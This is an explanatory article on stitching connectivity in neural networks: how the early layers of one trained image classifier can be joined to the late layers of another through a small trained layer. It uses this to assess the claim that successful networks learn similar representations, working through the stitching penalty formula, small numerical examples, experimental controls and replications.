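# Stitching connectivity and the claim that all successful neural networks learn similar representations

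## What it means for two trained networks to be alike inside

Two neural networks with the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers) have stitching connectivity if a researcher can cut both at any layer, join the early part of one to the late part of the other with a small trained layer, and get a combined network that classifies almost as well as the originals. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) coined the term for image classifiers in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* and conjectured that standard training nearly always produces pairs of networks with this property. They took their experiments as evidence for the broader idea that all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations.

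The larger idea is hard to test, or even to state, because two networks can compute exactly the same function while hardly any of their internal numbers match.

### A layered classifier and its training

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values as input and outputs one score per category. Its answer is the category with the highest score. Beery (2022), in *Introduction to Deep Learning*, defines neural networks as stacks of linear transformations with simple nonlinear steps in between. Without the nonlinear steps, the stack would be equivalent to a single linear transformation. Each layer consists of units. A unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to get its activation. This function is usually the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

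Most networks in this literature are convolutional. A unit in such a network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so its activations form a map, or channel. Bansal and colleagues mainly used residual networks (ResNets), which are convolutional networks with shortcuts that carry activations past some layers.

A trained network's weights stay the same from picture to picture, while its activations change. A layer's representation of a picture is the list of activations it produces for that picture. The word "representation" also refers to the function that produces the list. Torralba, Isola and Freeman point out in *Foundations of Computer Vision* that every layer has its own representation. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* to test whether two representation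 functions capture the same visual information.

Training starts from random weights. At each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the training program runs a small random batch of labelled pictures through the network, computes the loss, a number that grows with the error of the network's scores, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The program also shuffles the pictures before each pass through the data, which keeps the updates from running in a cycle (Bereyhi, 2024, *Applied Deep Learning*). Bansal and colleagues trained their smaller ResNets for 64,000 steps, randomly cropping and mirroring the pictures during training.

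A single number, the random seed, determines all these random choices. Changing the seed changes practically every weight in the finished network but hardly affects its performance. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of small five-layer networks from different seeds, and their accuracy was 91.3%, plus or minus 0.2 points.

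Training error is the share of training pictures that the network gets wrong. Test error is the same share for pictures not used in training. Test error is the one that matters, because a large network can memorise its training set. A "successful" network, in the claim, is one with low test error.

Two datasets recur throughout. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers each) in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing, so one percentage point of test error is 100 images. Random guessing would give 90% error. An early convolutional network had an error of 18%, or 11% when its training included altered copies of the images.

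ImageNet is much bigger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a version in which each photograph has one correct label out of 1,000. ImageNet (2017) lists 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images for this version. The organisers keep the test labels private, so researchers often report error on the validation images instead, as Lenc and Vedaldi did.

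### Why weights and units do not match up one by one

Comparing two networks unit by unit and weight by weight can make them look different even when they compute the same function. In a layer with two units, for example, swapping the units along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, but the units no longer match the original by position.

Suppose the two units have activations 3 and 1 for some picture, and the next layer computes a score from them with weights 2 and 5. The score is 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11. If we swap the units along with their incoming weights, the layer outputs 1 and 3. If we also swap the next layer's weights, the score is still 5 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 11. The same holds for every picture, so the function has not changed, although comparing the original and swapped networks position by position would show differences. But if we connect the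 swapped layer to the original next layer, the score is 2 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 17.

The general argument is short. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives it for a two-layer network f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights and σ is the nonlinear function. Let P be a table that reorders the units and Pᵀ the table that puts them back. Then

(W₂Pᵀ) σ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

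The first step works because σ acts on each unit separately, so reordering the units before or after applying it gives the same result. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) notes that channels in a convolutional network can be reordered in the same way. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ orderings, and random initialisation favours none of them.

Lenc and Vedaldi fed the output of one ImageNet network's early layers into the late layers of another, with no translation in between. The combined network's error was above 99%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing.

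Units can also be mixed together. In the earlier example, the activations were 3 and 1. If the layer instead outputs their sum and difference, 4 and 2, and the next layer's weights become 3.5 and −1.5, the score is still 3.5 × 4 − 1.5 × 2 = 11. Neither new unit corresponds to either old one, so matching units one to one cannot align the two versions. For networks without nonlinear steps, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write the rule as replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹, where g is any invertible mixture and g⁻¹ is the inverse that lets the next layer undo it.

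A ReLU restricts this freedom. If two weighted sums are 3 and −2, adding them and then applying the ReLU gives 1, while applying the ReLU first and then adding gives 3. A mixture before the ReLU is generally not equivalent to any mixture after it. Godfrey and colleagues worked out which mixtures do have an equivalent for several common nonlinear functions. Every invertible mixture has one when there is no nonlinearity, but with a ReLU only reordering and multiplication by positive numbers do.

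In another experiment, researchers scrambled one layer of a small CIFAR-10 network just before its nonlinear step, froze everything up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 more passes through the data. The later layers recovered much better when the channels had been randomly reordered and rescaled than when they had been randomly rotated, which blends them all together.

This matters for stitching because two separately trained networks are not just reorderings of each other. When Godfrey and colleagues joined such networks, a translation limited to reordering and rescaling worked noticeably worse than a general linear one. A linear layer inserted *after* the ReLU can apply or undo any invertible linear mixture of activations. Any sensible comparison of two networks therefore has to ignore some differences, and the choice of which ones to ignore partly determines whether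 the networks count as alike.

### Snowflakes or Anna Karenina

Bansal and colleagues frame the question with two extremes, which they call cartoons.

In the snowflakes scenario, networks with different starting weights, architectures or training objectives end up with very different and completely incompatible internals. Even two runs that share data, architecture and task might reach solutions with very different properties, and changing the data, width or task could make them differ more. The scenario is plausible because a large network has exponentially many weight settings that fit its training data perfectly, even when settings that differ only in the order of their neurons are counted as one. Each setting could, in principle, produce the network's decisions in a different way, for instance by memorising its particular training set.

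The opposite extreme is the Anna Karenina scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. The name comes from the opening of Tolstoy's novel, where happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. The paper's example is the curve detector, a part of a network that responds to curved edges. Every good vision network would have curve detectors, and a network with more data, units or training time would have better ones. The example is only an illustration, since stitching measures how well a whole layer works in another network and does not identify what any single unit responds to.

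Bansal and colleagues draw two predictions from this scenario. The first, which they call "all roads lead to Rome", is that the layers of successful networks should be interchangeable, whatever the starting weights, architecture or task. Suppose two successful networks, A and B, are cut after the same layer. Training has fitted B's late layers to the representation that B's early layers produce. If A's early layers produce roughly the same representation, replacing B's early layers with A's should reduce accuracy only slightly.

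The derivation relies on two assumptions, one about depth and one about translation between the networks. Two networks could build the same representations at different rates, so layer 5 of A might resemble layer 8 of B, and a cut at equal depth would then understate their similarity. A direct swap fails even between two copies of one network whose units are in a different order, as the two-unit example showed, so the prediction has to allow a translating layer in between. That layer has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn to turn almost anything into input that B can use. The prediction is therefore that the representations agree up to a simple translation.

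The other prediction, "more is better", requires more than similar representations. If A is the more successful network and its representation is a better version of B's, then A's early layers should give B's late layers a cleaner form of the input they already use, and the combined network should outperform B.

Different networks could easily have learned incompatible representations. Bansal and colleagues imagine a network trained on little data that has learned only simple features, such as a patch of sky or a horizontal line, and a network trained on plenty of data that relies on complex ones, such as a blue eye or a furry ear. The weaker network's late layers couldn't decode the complex features, so replacing its early layers with those of the better network would make it perform worse.

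If both predictions hold, the extreme form of the snowflakes scenario is wrong, because in it the networks are completely incompatible. The Anna Karenina scenario does not necessarily follow, since there are many possibilities between these two simplified pictures. The paper describes networks as ending up very similar only "in a certain sense".

### Three readings of "similar"

Whether two networks behave alike is a separate question from whether they are alike inside. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) distinguishes functional measures, which compare the networks' outputs, from representational measures, which compare their intermediate layers, and regards each as a partial view. Equal test error is a weaker measure of similarity than either, because two networks with 5% error may fail on different images. This literature uses "similar" in at least three senses when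 describing the inside of networks.

In terms of **usability**, network A's representation is similar to network B's if B's late layers can perform the task using A's representation after a simple transformation. Stitching tests this and measures the result in a familiar unit, added test error. This kind of similarity depends on the task, and it can hold from A to B but not from B to A.

Two representations can be similar in the sense that they contain the same information, so that whatever can be worked out about the picture from one can also be worked out from the other. Lenc and Vedaldi come close to this with their definition of equivalence: φ′ is equivalent to φ if some map E gives φ′(x) ≈ Eφ(x) for every picture x. They also saw that such a map always exists if φ loses nothing about the picture. For example, every layer of any network can be computed from the raw pixels, but nobody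 would conclude that the pixels resemble a late layer. So what matters is how simple E is. A map from φ to φ′ also shows only that φ contains at least as much information as φ′. Showing that they contain equal information requires a map back as well.

Two networks can be alike in their geometry, meaning which pictures a layer places close together and which far apart. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) describes this geometry with a table that has one row and one column per picture. Each entry is the inner product of two pictures' activation lists, calculated by multiplying the lists unit by unit and adding up the results. The table determines all the distances between pictures. Many similarity scores depend only on the two networks' tables, including centered kernel alignment (CKA), which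 runs from 0 to 1.

The distances between a network's activations can change without changing the function it computes. Suppose a two-unit layer gives three pictures the activations (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3). The first picture is at distance 1 from the second and distance 2 from the third. If we multiply the first unit's activation by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, which is possible even in a ReLU network, those distances become 10 and 2. The first picture's nearest neighbour is now the third picture instead of the second, but the network's outputs have not changed.

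Theiss and colleagues found the same thing in tiny ReLU networks trained on XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. After they added redundant units, two networks could compute an identical function with nearly uncorrelated tables, or different functions with highly correlated tables. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) had derived both results mathematically for two-layer linear networks.

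A few simple changes to a layer show how two networks can be alike under one of the three readings but not another. Bansal and colleagues discuss the last two changes. Here "usable" means usable after a linear translation that treats every position in the picture the same way, the kind they chose for convolutional networks.

| Change to the representation | Still usable? | Same information about the picture? | Same geometry? |
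| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reorder the units | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multiply one unit by ten | Yes | Yes | No |
| Append 1,000 random numbers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shuffle the positions within every channel in one fixed way | No | Yes | Yes |

The random numbers lower CKA but don't harm a stitched network, because the translating layer can give them zero weight. The shuffle leaves CKA unchanged because it preserves all distances, but it harms the stitched network by destroying the spatial layout that the later layers depend on.

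If two tables of inner products are exactly equal, the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation or reflection, so they contain the same information. Nearly equal tables guarantee much less, because a unit with very small activations can carry crucial information while barely affecting the inner products.

One representation can also be usable in place of another while containing less information, which is more awkward for the Anna Karenina scenario. If one network's early layers discarded everything about a picture except its class, a linear layer could translate each of the ten classes into a typical activation pattern for that class in the other network, whose late layers would then answer correctly. The stitch would succeed even if the other network's own representation also recorded the background, the pose and the colour of the animal.

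## The stitched network and the stitching penalty

Stitching tests usability, the first of the three readings. The researcher freezes the weights of two trained networks, then takes the layers up to a chosen cut from one, called the bottom network, and the layers after the cut from the other, called the top network. A small new layer, the stitching layer, connects them.

The researcher then trains only the stitching layer's weights, using the task's training set, to lower the combined network's loss. The training signal passes back through the top layers, which stay frozen. Finally, the researcher measures the combined network's error on the test set.

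Lenc and Vedaldi had already trained their stitching layer on the original task's loss. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues defined the same construction in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), independently of Bansal and colleagues and in the same year, and called it a Frankenstein network. They called training the stitching layer on the task's loss "task-loss matching". The alternative, direct matching, trains the layer to reproduce the top network's own activations at the cut, without regard to the final answers.

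### The formula and its sign

Bansal and colleagues define the lowest loss that stitching can reach as

L_ℓ(r; A) = inf L(A_>ℓ ∘ s ∘ r), taken over all s in S,

and the stitching penalty as

L_ℓ(r; A) − L(A).

The symbols mean the following.

- A is the top network. A_>ℓ is the part of A that turns the activations of its layer ℓ into class scores.
- r is the representation under test, a function that turns a picture into a list of d numbers. Usually r is the first ℓ layers of a bottom network B.
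- s is a single stitching layer, and S is the family of stitching layers that the researcher allows. Each s turns the d numbers from r into as many numbers as A has units in layer ℓ.
- The small circle means "applied after", so the expression runs from right to left: first r, then s, then the rest of A.
- L is the loss, for example the error on the CIFAR-10 test set.
- inf (infimum) is the lowest value that the loss reaches or approaches as s ranges over the family.

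The paper is inconsistent in how it uses the letters A and B. In its abstract and in the two predictions of the Anna Karenina scenario, A supplies the bottom layers and B the top ones, but in the paper's Section 2, which contains the formula, A supplies the top layers.

Bansal and colleagues also get the sign wrong just after the definition. They write that r is at least as good as A's first ℓ layers when the penalty is "non-negative", and the published version has the same wording. By their formula, the condition should be zero or negative, since a positive penalty means that the stitched network has the higher loss. The mistake may come from the same passage's use of test accuracy as an example of L. Higher accuracy is better, so "non-negative" would then be right, but the infimum would pick out the worst stitching layer instead of the best. Elsewhere, the paper defines the penalty as a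 difference in error and correctly treats a negative value as an improvement.

Suppose the top network has 5% error on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, or 500 mistakes. If the stitched network has 8% error, the penalty is +3 percentage points, or 300 extra mistakes. If it has 4% error, the penalty is −1 point, meaning the network makes 100 fewer mistakes with the borrowed early layers. Bansal and colleagues consider these units an advantage over CKA, because the difference between CKA scores of 0.9 and 0.8 is hard to interpret.

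The penalty measures only the net change in errors, so a stitched network that made 200 new errors and corrected 200 of the top network's would have a penalty of zero. For this reason, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) measures how closely the two networks' predictions agree, image by image. Csiszárik and colleagues usually report relative accuracy, which is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the top network's. The +3 points above would be a relative accuracy of 92/95, or about 97%.

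Two later papers restate the penalty in more theoretical terms. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses squared error as the loss and calls the difference "excess stitching risk". Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, start from cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. They show that the penalty, with negative values replaced by zero, measures the usable information about the label that the top network's own representation has and r lacks. "Usable" means usable by the frozen top layers with the help of an allowed stitching layer. Replacing negative values with zero makes sense for a measure of missing information, but it hides every case in which the swap improves the network, which are the cases the "more is better" prediction is about.

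### The measured penalty can be too high

Nobody can try every stitching layer in the family, so Bansal and colleagues approximate the infimum by training one layer on the training set, then estimate the penalty on the test set. Training may miss a better layer, so the measured penalty can be higher than the true one but not lower, apart from sampling error from the finite test set. This is why they interpret a measured 3% as a loss of *at most* 3%.

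The stitching penalty can be large, and it can depend on how training of the stitching layer begins. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined two large, frozen pretrained image models after layer 2 of 24, with DINOv2 at the bottom and SigLIP2 on top. On a satellite-image task, SigLIP2 with a linear classifier had 53.5% accuracy. When the stitching layer started from random weights and trained on the task loss, the stitched model reached only 25.1%, a penalty of about 28 points. When they first trained the layer to reproduce SigLIP2's final features and then continued with the task loss, the stitched model reached 51.7%, a penalty of about 2 points.

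Mai and colleagues attribute the failure to the many frozen layers after an early cut, since the training signal has to pass back through all of them to reach the stitching layer. For a cut after layer 22, the same change in starting point improved the result by only about 3 points. Csiszárik and colleagues, working with much smaller networks, got their most stable results by starting from the direct-matching solution, which has an exact formula. A high penalty at an early cut is therefore weaker evidence of incompatibility than it seems.

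### A two-unit example

The earlier two-unit layer shows how the formula works. The top network's next layer expects the activations (x₁, x₂) and computes the score 2x₁ + 5x₂. The bottom network supplies the sum and the difference instead:

u₁ = x₁ + x₂ and u₂ = x₁ − x₂.

For a picture with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the top network normally receives (3, 1) and computes a score of 11. If it receives (4, 2) with no stitching layer, its score is 2 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 18.

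Adding the two equations gives u₁ + u₂ = 2x₁, and subtracting them gives u₁ − u₂ = 2x₂. The stitching layer that restores the original activations is therefore the 2×2 matrix

| | u₁ | u₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ = | ½ | ½ |
| x₂ = | ½ | −½ |

It turns (4, 2) into (3, 1), and the score is 11 again. Since it does this for every picture, the stitched network computes exactly what the top network computes, and the penalty is zero.

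That result depends on the family S. If S contained only reorderings of the units, the top network could receive only (4, 2) or (2, 4), which give scores of 18 and 24, and neither is correct. Bansal and colleagues use the choice of family to decide which differences between representations to ignore. Allowing every reordering makes the penalty independent of the order of the units, and allowing every linear map also makes it independent of invertible linear mixing.

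Now delete the second coordinate, so that the bottom network supplies only x₁ + x₂. Whether this matters depends on the task.

Suppose the top network has to decide whether x₁ + x₂ is greater than 4, and does so by adding its two inputs. The stitching layer can send half of u₁ to each input. The top network adds the halves, gets the correct sum and makes the same decisions as before. The penalty is still zero, although one of the two numbers is missing.

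Suppose instead that the task is to tell whether x₁ is greater than x₂, and that the intact top network never makes a mistake. Let x₁ and x₂ vary independently, with the same distribution. A sum of 4 is as likely to come from (3, 1) as from (1, 3), and the same is true of every other sum. The stitched network can only guess, so its error is 50% and the penalty is +50 points. A more powerful stitching layer would not help, because the bottom network has discarded the information about which input is larger.

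The bottom network supplied the same number in both cases. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the task as a drawback of a measure that ignores irrelevant features.

Direction also matters in this example, because a linear map can compute the sum from the pair (x₁, x₂), but no map can recover the pair from the sum. Almudévar and Ortega therefore require a successful stitch in each direction before they call two representations functionally similar. They also prove that two representations with the same information about a detailed set of labels have the same information about any coarser labels computed from it. The reverse does not hold, since two networks could have the same information for separating animals from vehicles but different information for separating cats from dogs.

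### The stitching layer of 2021

For convolutional networks, Bansal and colleagues used a 1×1 convolution with a batch normalisation on each side. A layer with 64 channels has 64 activations at each position in the picture. The 1×1 convolution multiplies these by the same matrix at every position to produce the activations for the top network. It can mix channels but cannot move information between positions. Batch normalisation rescales each channel to a standard average and spread, then multiplies it by one learned number and adds another. Once the network is trained, this is a fixed multiplication and addition per channel, so it makes training easier without enlarging the set of functions the stitching layer can compute.

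With 64 channels on both sides, the convolution has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. An unrestricted linear map between two such layers, each with 32 by 32 positions, would need about 4.3 billion weights.

They also stitched vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and pass a list of numbers for each patch, called a token, through a series of blocks. Their transformer had 12 blocks and 768 numbers per token, so the stitching layer was a single 768×768 matrix applied to every token. They cut the ResNets only between residual blocks (the groups of layers that a shortcut spans) to save computation, and they expected cuts inside a block to give the same result.

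They kept the layer weak so that a low penalty could not come from the layer's own learning. Athanasiadis and colleagues say the layer needs enough flexibility for a non-trivial translation but should not give the stitched network more capacity than the two joined parts have together. Researchers usually use an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant for each output. But Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found that affine stitching layers can produce misleadingly good results.

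The next layer can also absorb a linear stitching layer. In the two-unit example, multiplying the next layer's weights (2, 5) by the matrix gives (3.5, −1.5), the same weights that compensated for the sum-and-difference mixture earlier. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the stitched network has the same architecture as the two originals, which is exactly true for a plain convolutional network. In a ResNet, a shortcut also carries the stitched activations past the next convolution, so absorbing the layer would require weights on that shortcut too.

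### Checking that the stitching layer does not do the work

To test whether the stitching layer could solve the task by itself, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained bottom network, with random weights, to a trained top network. If it could, this combination would also have a low penalty. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the penalty was high, especially at late layers. A low penalty between two trained networks at late layers must therefore depend partly on what the bottom network has learned.

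At early cuts, the penalty was low even for the untrained network. Bansal and colleagues infer that the early layers of a trained network behave much like random ones, and CKA showed the same trend. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) repeated the control with 16 small ResNet architectures, which had above 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained and about 10% when untrained. Stitching accuracy was low for most combinations with an untrained network but high for some of the earliest cuts. They attribute the high accuracy to the stitching layer's ability to easily undo a few random layers and give the top network usable input.

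Random layers can even help. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained linear classifiers on the layers of an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the random features alone reduced the error from 8% to 2%.

On either explanation, a low penalty after the first few layers is poor evidence that two networks have learned the same thing, because an untrained network also has a low penalty there. The untrained network's penalty at the same layer is a better baseline than zero. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* likewise suggests stitching from a random network to quantify unwanted learning.

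Bansal and colleagues also varied the strength of the stitching layer, using kernels of size 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 to join two ResNet-18 networks trained from different seeds. A kernel of size 9 combines activations from a 9×9 neighbourhood and has 81 times as many weights as a 1×1 kernel. Kernel size made very little difference to the test error, so the weakest layer was already sufficient for these pairs. But the penalty between them was small to begin with, which left a stronger layer little to improve. The test also used only trained bottom networks, so it does not establish that a 9×9 kernel would also fail to compensate for an untrained one.

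Mai and colleagues used a different control, the self-stitch, which inserts the same stitching layer into a single network at the same cut. Any gain in accuracy from a self-stitch must come from the extra layer and its training. Their networks had been pretrained on other data, so the stitching layer could improve accuracy just by adapting to the new task. This was less of a concern in the 2021 CIFAR-10 experiments, where the stitching layer generally trained on the same task as the top network.

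### Why not retrain the top layers, or use a linear probe?

Stitching is a compromise between joining two networks unchanged and changing them a great deal. Joining them unchanged fails badly, as the direct swaps by Lenc and Vedaldi showed. Csiszárik and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10, where the average cross-entropy relative to the top network's own outputs was 6.99 for a ten-layer network and 4.69 for a ResNet-20. Both scores are worse than the 2.30 that would come from giving all ten classes equal probability.

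At the other extreme, a researcher could keep the bottom network's early layers and retrain everything after them. Bansal and colleagues tried this with ResNet-164, a much deeper network. They froze the first layers of an untrained copy, reset the later layers and trained those on the task. The later layers have so many adjustable weights that they could learn to work with random features, so good performance after retraining could fail to distinguish a trained bottom network from a random one.

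A linear probe is a more common tool. Alain and Bengio train a new linear classifier to predict the class directly from a layer's activations, leaving the network unchanged. The probe has a practical advantage over a stitching layer because its training problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

But probes work badly on early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Alain and Bengio measured a probe error of 99% on the input, 94% after the first residual block, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last. The early layers are useful, since all the later layers depend on them, yet a linear classifier can extract almost nothing from them. The later layers have to combine local edges and textures over many nonlinear steps before the classes become linearly separable. Some of the error in early layers may also come from the method, because Alain and Bengio kept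 the probes small by averaging each channel over all positions, which removes the spatial layout.

A probe would therefore rank an early layer of an excellent network below a late layer of a mediocre one. It also cannot show whether another network could use the representation. A stitching layer instead passes the early features to the top network's remaining layers, which were trained to process features from that depth.

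The difference between the two methods disappears at the last cut, where only a linear output layer remains. A linear stitching layer followed by a linear output layer is itself a linear classifier. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* proves, for squared error, that the stitched network's lowest loss then equals the bottom network's loss. The penalty at that cut is therefore the difference between the two intact networks' losses, so two networks with equal losses would have a penalty of zero there, however different their representations were.

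## Networks that differ only in random seed and training sample

The easiest case for the Anna Karenina scenario is a pair of networks with the same architecture and training recipe that differ only in their random seeds and perhaps in their training images. If these networks couldn't use each other's early layers, there would be little reason to expect that networks trained in different ways could. Earlier studies of such pairs had reached varied conclusions. Bansal and colleagues proposed a formal definition and a conjecture about them.

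### From one network to the other, layer by layer

Take two trained networks, A and B, with L layers each (L is the number of layers here, not the loss). S_i is the stitched network with B's first i layers at the bottom, A's remaining layers on top, and the best available stitching layer in between. As i goes from 0 to L, the sequence S₀, S₁, …, S_L turns A into B. For a network with three layers it looks like this:

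| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S₀ | A's | A's | A's |
| S₁ | B's | A's, adjusted | A's |
| S₂ | B's | B's | A's, adjusted |
| S₃ | B's | B's | B's |

The table has no column for the stitching layer because the next layer can absorb it, which produces the "adjusted" layer. Every network in the sequence therefore has the same architecture as A and B, apart from a few extra shortcut weights in ResNets and transformers, and all but one of its layers are copied exactly from A or B.

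Under the paper's Definition 1, A and B are stitching-connected if every S_i has a test loss comparable to A's. Conjecture 2, which the paper labels informal, is that "for natural architectures and data-distributions", two networks with the same architecture are stitching-connected if SGD trained them with independent random seeds on independent training sets from the same distribution. The surrounding text applies this to almost all minima that SGD reaches, meaning weight settings that training can no longer improve. The paper gives no threshold for "comparable" and no definition of "natural", so a single pair that failed to stitch wouldn't refute the conjecture.

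### Six architectures on CIFAR-10

Bansal and colleagues trained two copies of each of six networks from different random starting weights. Three were ResNet-18s with 32, 64 and 128 channels in the first layer. The others were the much deeper ResNet-164, a plain five-layer convolutional network, and a vision transformer. They trained the transformers on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million synthetic images that a generative model produced in the style of CIFAR-10, and then stitched them on CIFAR-10 itself.

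At every cut, the stitched network's test error stayed close to that of the two originals. The paper summarises the added error as up to 3 percentage points. That is very little compared with the 90% error of random guessing, but it would raise a top network's error from 5% to 8%, which is 60% more mistakes.

The evidence for the conjecture comes mainly from the middle cuts, because an untrained bottom network also does well at the earliest cuts and the last cut leaves almost nothing of the top network to test.

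The conjecture also covers networks trained on independent training sets, but the evidence for this case is thinner. The paper reports in one sentence, without figures, that networks trained on disjoint sets of images gave a similar result. This case matters because two networks trained on the same 50,000 images could both learn quirks of those images.

Two networks per architecture is also a small sample for a claim about almost all pairs. Even if one pair in five failed to stitch, six tested pairs would all succeed about a quarter of the time.

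### The Budapest replication

Csiszárik and colleagues ran much the same test in the same year and averaged ten runs per setting. They trained a ten-layer convolutional network called Tiny-10 (average accuracy 86.55%) and a ResNet-20 (91.95%) on CIFAR-10, and Inception V1 on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes each. The two networks in each pair had different starting weights and saw the training images in a different order. The researchers trained the stitching layer to reproduce the top network's final outputs instead of the true labels, but they tried both and found that the choice did not affect their main observations.

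ResNet-20 pairs came close to the top network's accuracy at most cuts, and Tiny-10 pairs lost some accuracy without collapsing. On CelebA, relative accuracy was between 99.84% and 100.08% at every cut. Relative accuracy understates the loss here, because always giving the more common answer for each attribute already scores 87.63%, but the worst cut still lost only about 1.3% of the top network's gain over that baseline.

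The researchers also varied the optimiser (SGD or Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight) and trained networks with and without batch normalisation. They found no pair they considered unmatchable. Their worst result was a relative accuracy of 80%, after the first convolution of ResNet-20. If the top network has average accuracy, this is a penalty of about 18 percentage points, six times the largest penalty in Bansal and colleagues' summary.

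Width may explain part of the difference. The first layer of this ResNet-20 has 16 channels, half as many as the narrowest of the three ResNet-18s in the six-architecture experiment. Csiszárik and colleagues found that relative accuracy rose as they widened the network up to fourfold. Training may also have failed to find a better stitching layer, which is why the researchers describe their accuracies as lower bounds.

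The researchers also trained several stitching layers for the same cut between the same two Tiny-10 networks, each from a different random start, and averaged the successful ones in pairs. At most cuts, the average worked about as well as the two layers it combined. At the first three layers it often didn't, so more than one distinct mapping seems to work there.

### Direction and unusual starting points

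The sequence S₀ to S_L always has B at the bottom and A on top, but Definition 1 refers to networks that can be stitched "to each other". Stitching can succeed in one direction and fail in the other even when both networks are perfect, as a small hand-built example shows.

Let the input be three numbers a, b and s, each 0 or 1, where s is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1. The task is to output s. Network A's first layer passes on a and b, and its later layers compute whether exactly one of them is 1. Network B's first layer passes on s alone, and its later layers only check whether the number they receive is above one half. Both networks give the correct output on every input.

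With B at the bottom and A on top, the stitching layer can send s to one of A's inputs and 0 to the other. A's output is then correct, and the penalty is zero. With A at the bottom, the stitching layer has to compute a number from a and b that is above one half for (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not for (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weighted sum plus a constant can do that, because its values for (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same sum as its values for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The stitched network therefore gets at least one of the four cases wrong, so if all four are equally common, the penalty is at least 25 points.

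The one-way formula is less of a problem when the two networks are runs of the same recipe. The choice of which run to call A is arbitrary, so if 2% of pairs fail in one direction, 2% also fail in the other, and at most 4% fail in either. The gap between the formula and the words therefore doesn't undermine the conjecture about typical pairs. A particular pair still needs to be tested in both directions. So do networks with different training, because the symmetry argument doesn't apply to them.

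Unusual starting weights are a more serious limit. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) deliberately created bad starting weights by training networks to memorise copies of the training images with some pixels blanked out and a random label for each copy. They then trained the same networks on the real images with the correct labels, using plain SGD. From these weights, a ResNet-18 fit every CIFAR-10 training image but had a test accuracy of only 56.0%. From ordinary random weights, plain SGD also fit every training image, but test accuracy was 84.8%.

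Let A be one of the good networks and B one of the bad ones. The last member of the sequence, S_L, is B itself, whose error is 29 points higher than A's, so the pair fails Definition 1 regardless of the stitching layers. Because SGD reached both networks, the claim about "almost all minima" must refer to minima that SGD reaches from ordinary random starting weights. Bansal and colleagues presumably meant this, since they cite this paper when they describe how differently two runs might turn out.

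### Other ways to connect two networks

Each network of a given architecture corresponds to a point in a weight space, which has one dimension for every weight. The stitched networks S₀ to S_L form a sequence of points between A and B in this space. Researchers had already studied other kinds of connections between trained networks, whose similar names make them easy to confuse with stitching connectivity.

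| Property | Networks in between that must perform well | Adjustment allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stitching connectivity | One for each cut, with layers from both networks | A small trained layer at the cut |
| Mode connectivity | Every point on some continuous path, curved if necessary | None |
| Linear connectivity | Every weighted average of the two networks' weights | None |
| Linear connectivity after reordering | The same | Reordering one network's units first |
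| Layerwise linear feature connectivity | The same, with every layer's activations averaging too | None, or reordering first |

A straight line is a path, so linear connectivity implies mode connectivity. Linear connectivity usually fails for independently trained networks, and the two-unit layer from earlier shows one reason. The original had activations 3 and 1 and outgoing weights 2 and 5, and its reordered copy had activations 1 and 3 and outgoing weights 5 and 2. Halfway between them, both activations are 2 and both weights are 3.5, so the score is 14 instead of 11. When the original's activations are 1 and 3, the correct score is 17, but the halfway network still gives 14, so its score no longer distinguishes the two cases. The original and its copy stitch perfectly with a reordering as the stitching layer, so stitching connectivity doesn't imply linear connectivity.

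#### Straight lines after reordering

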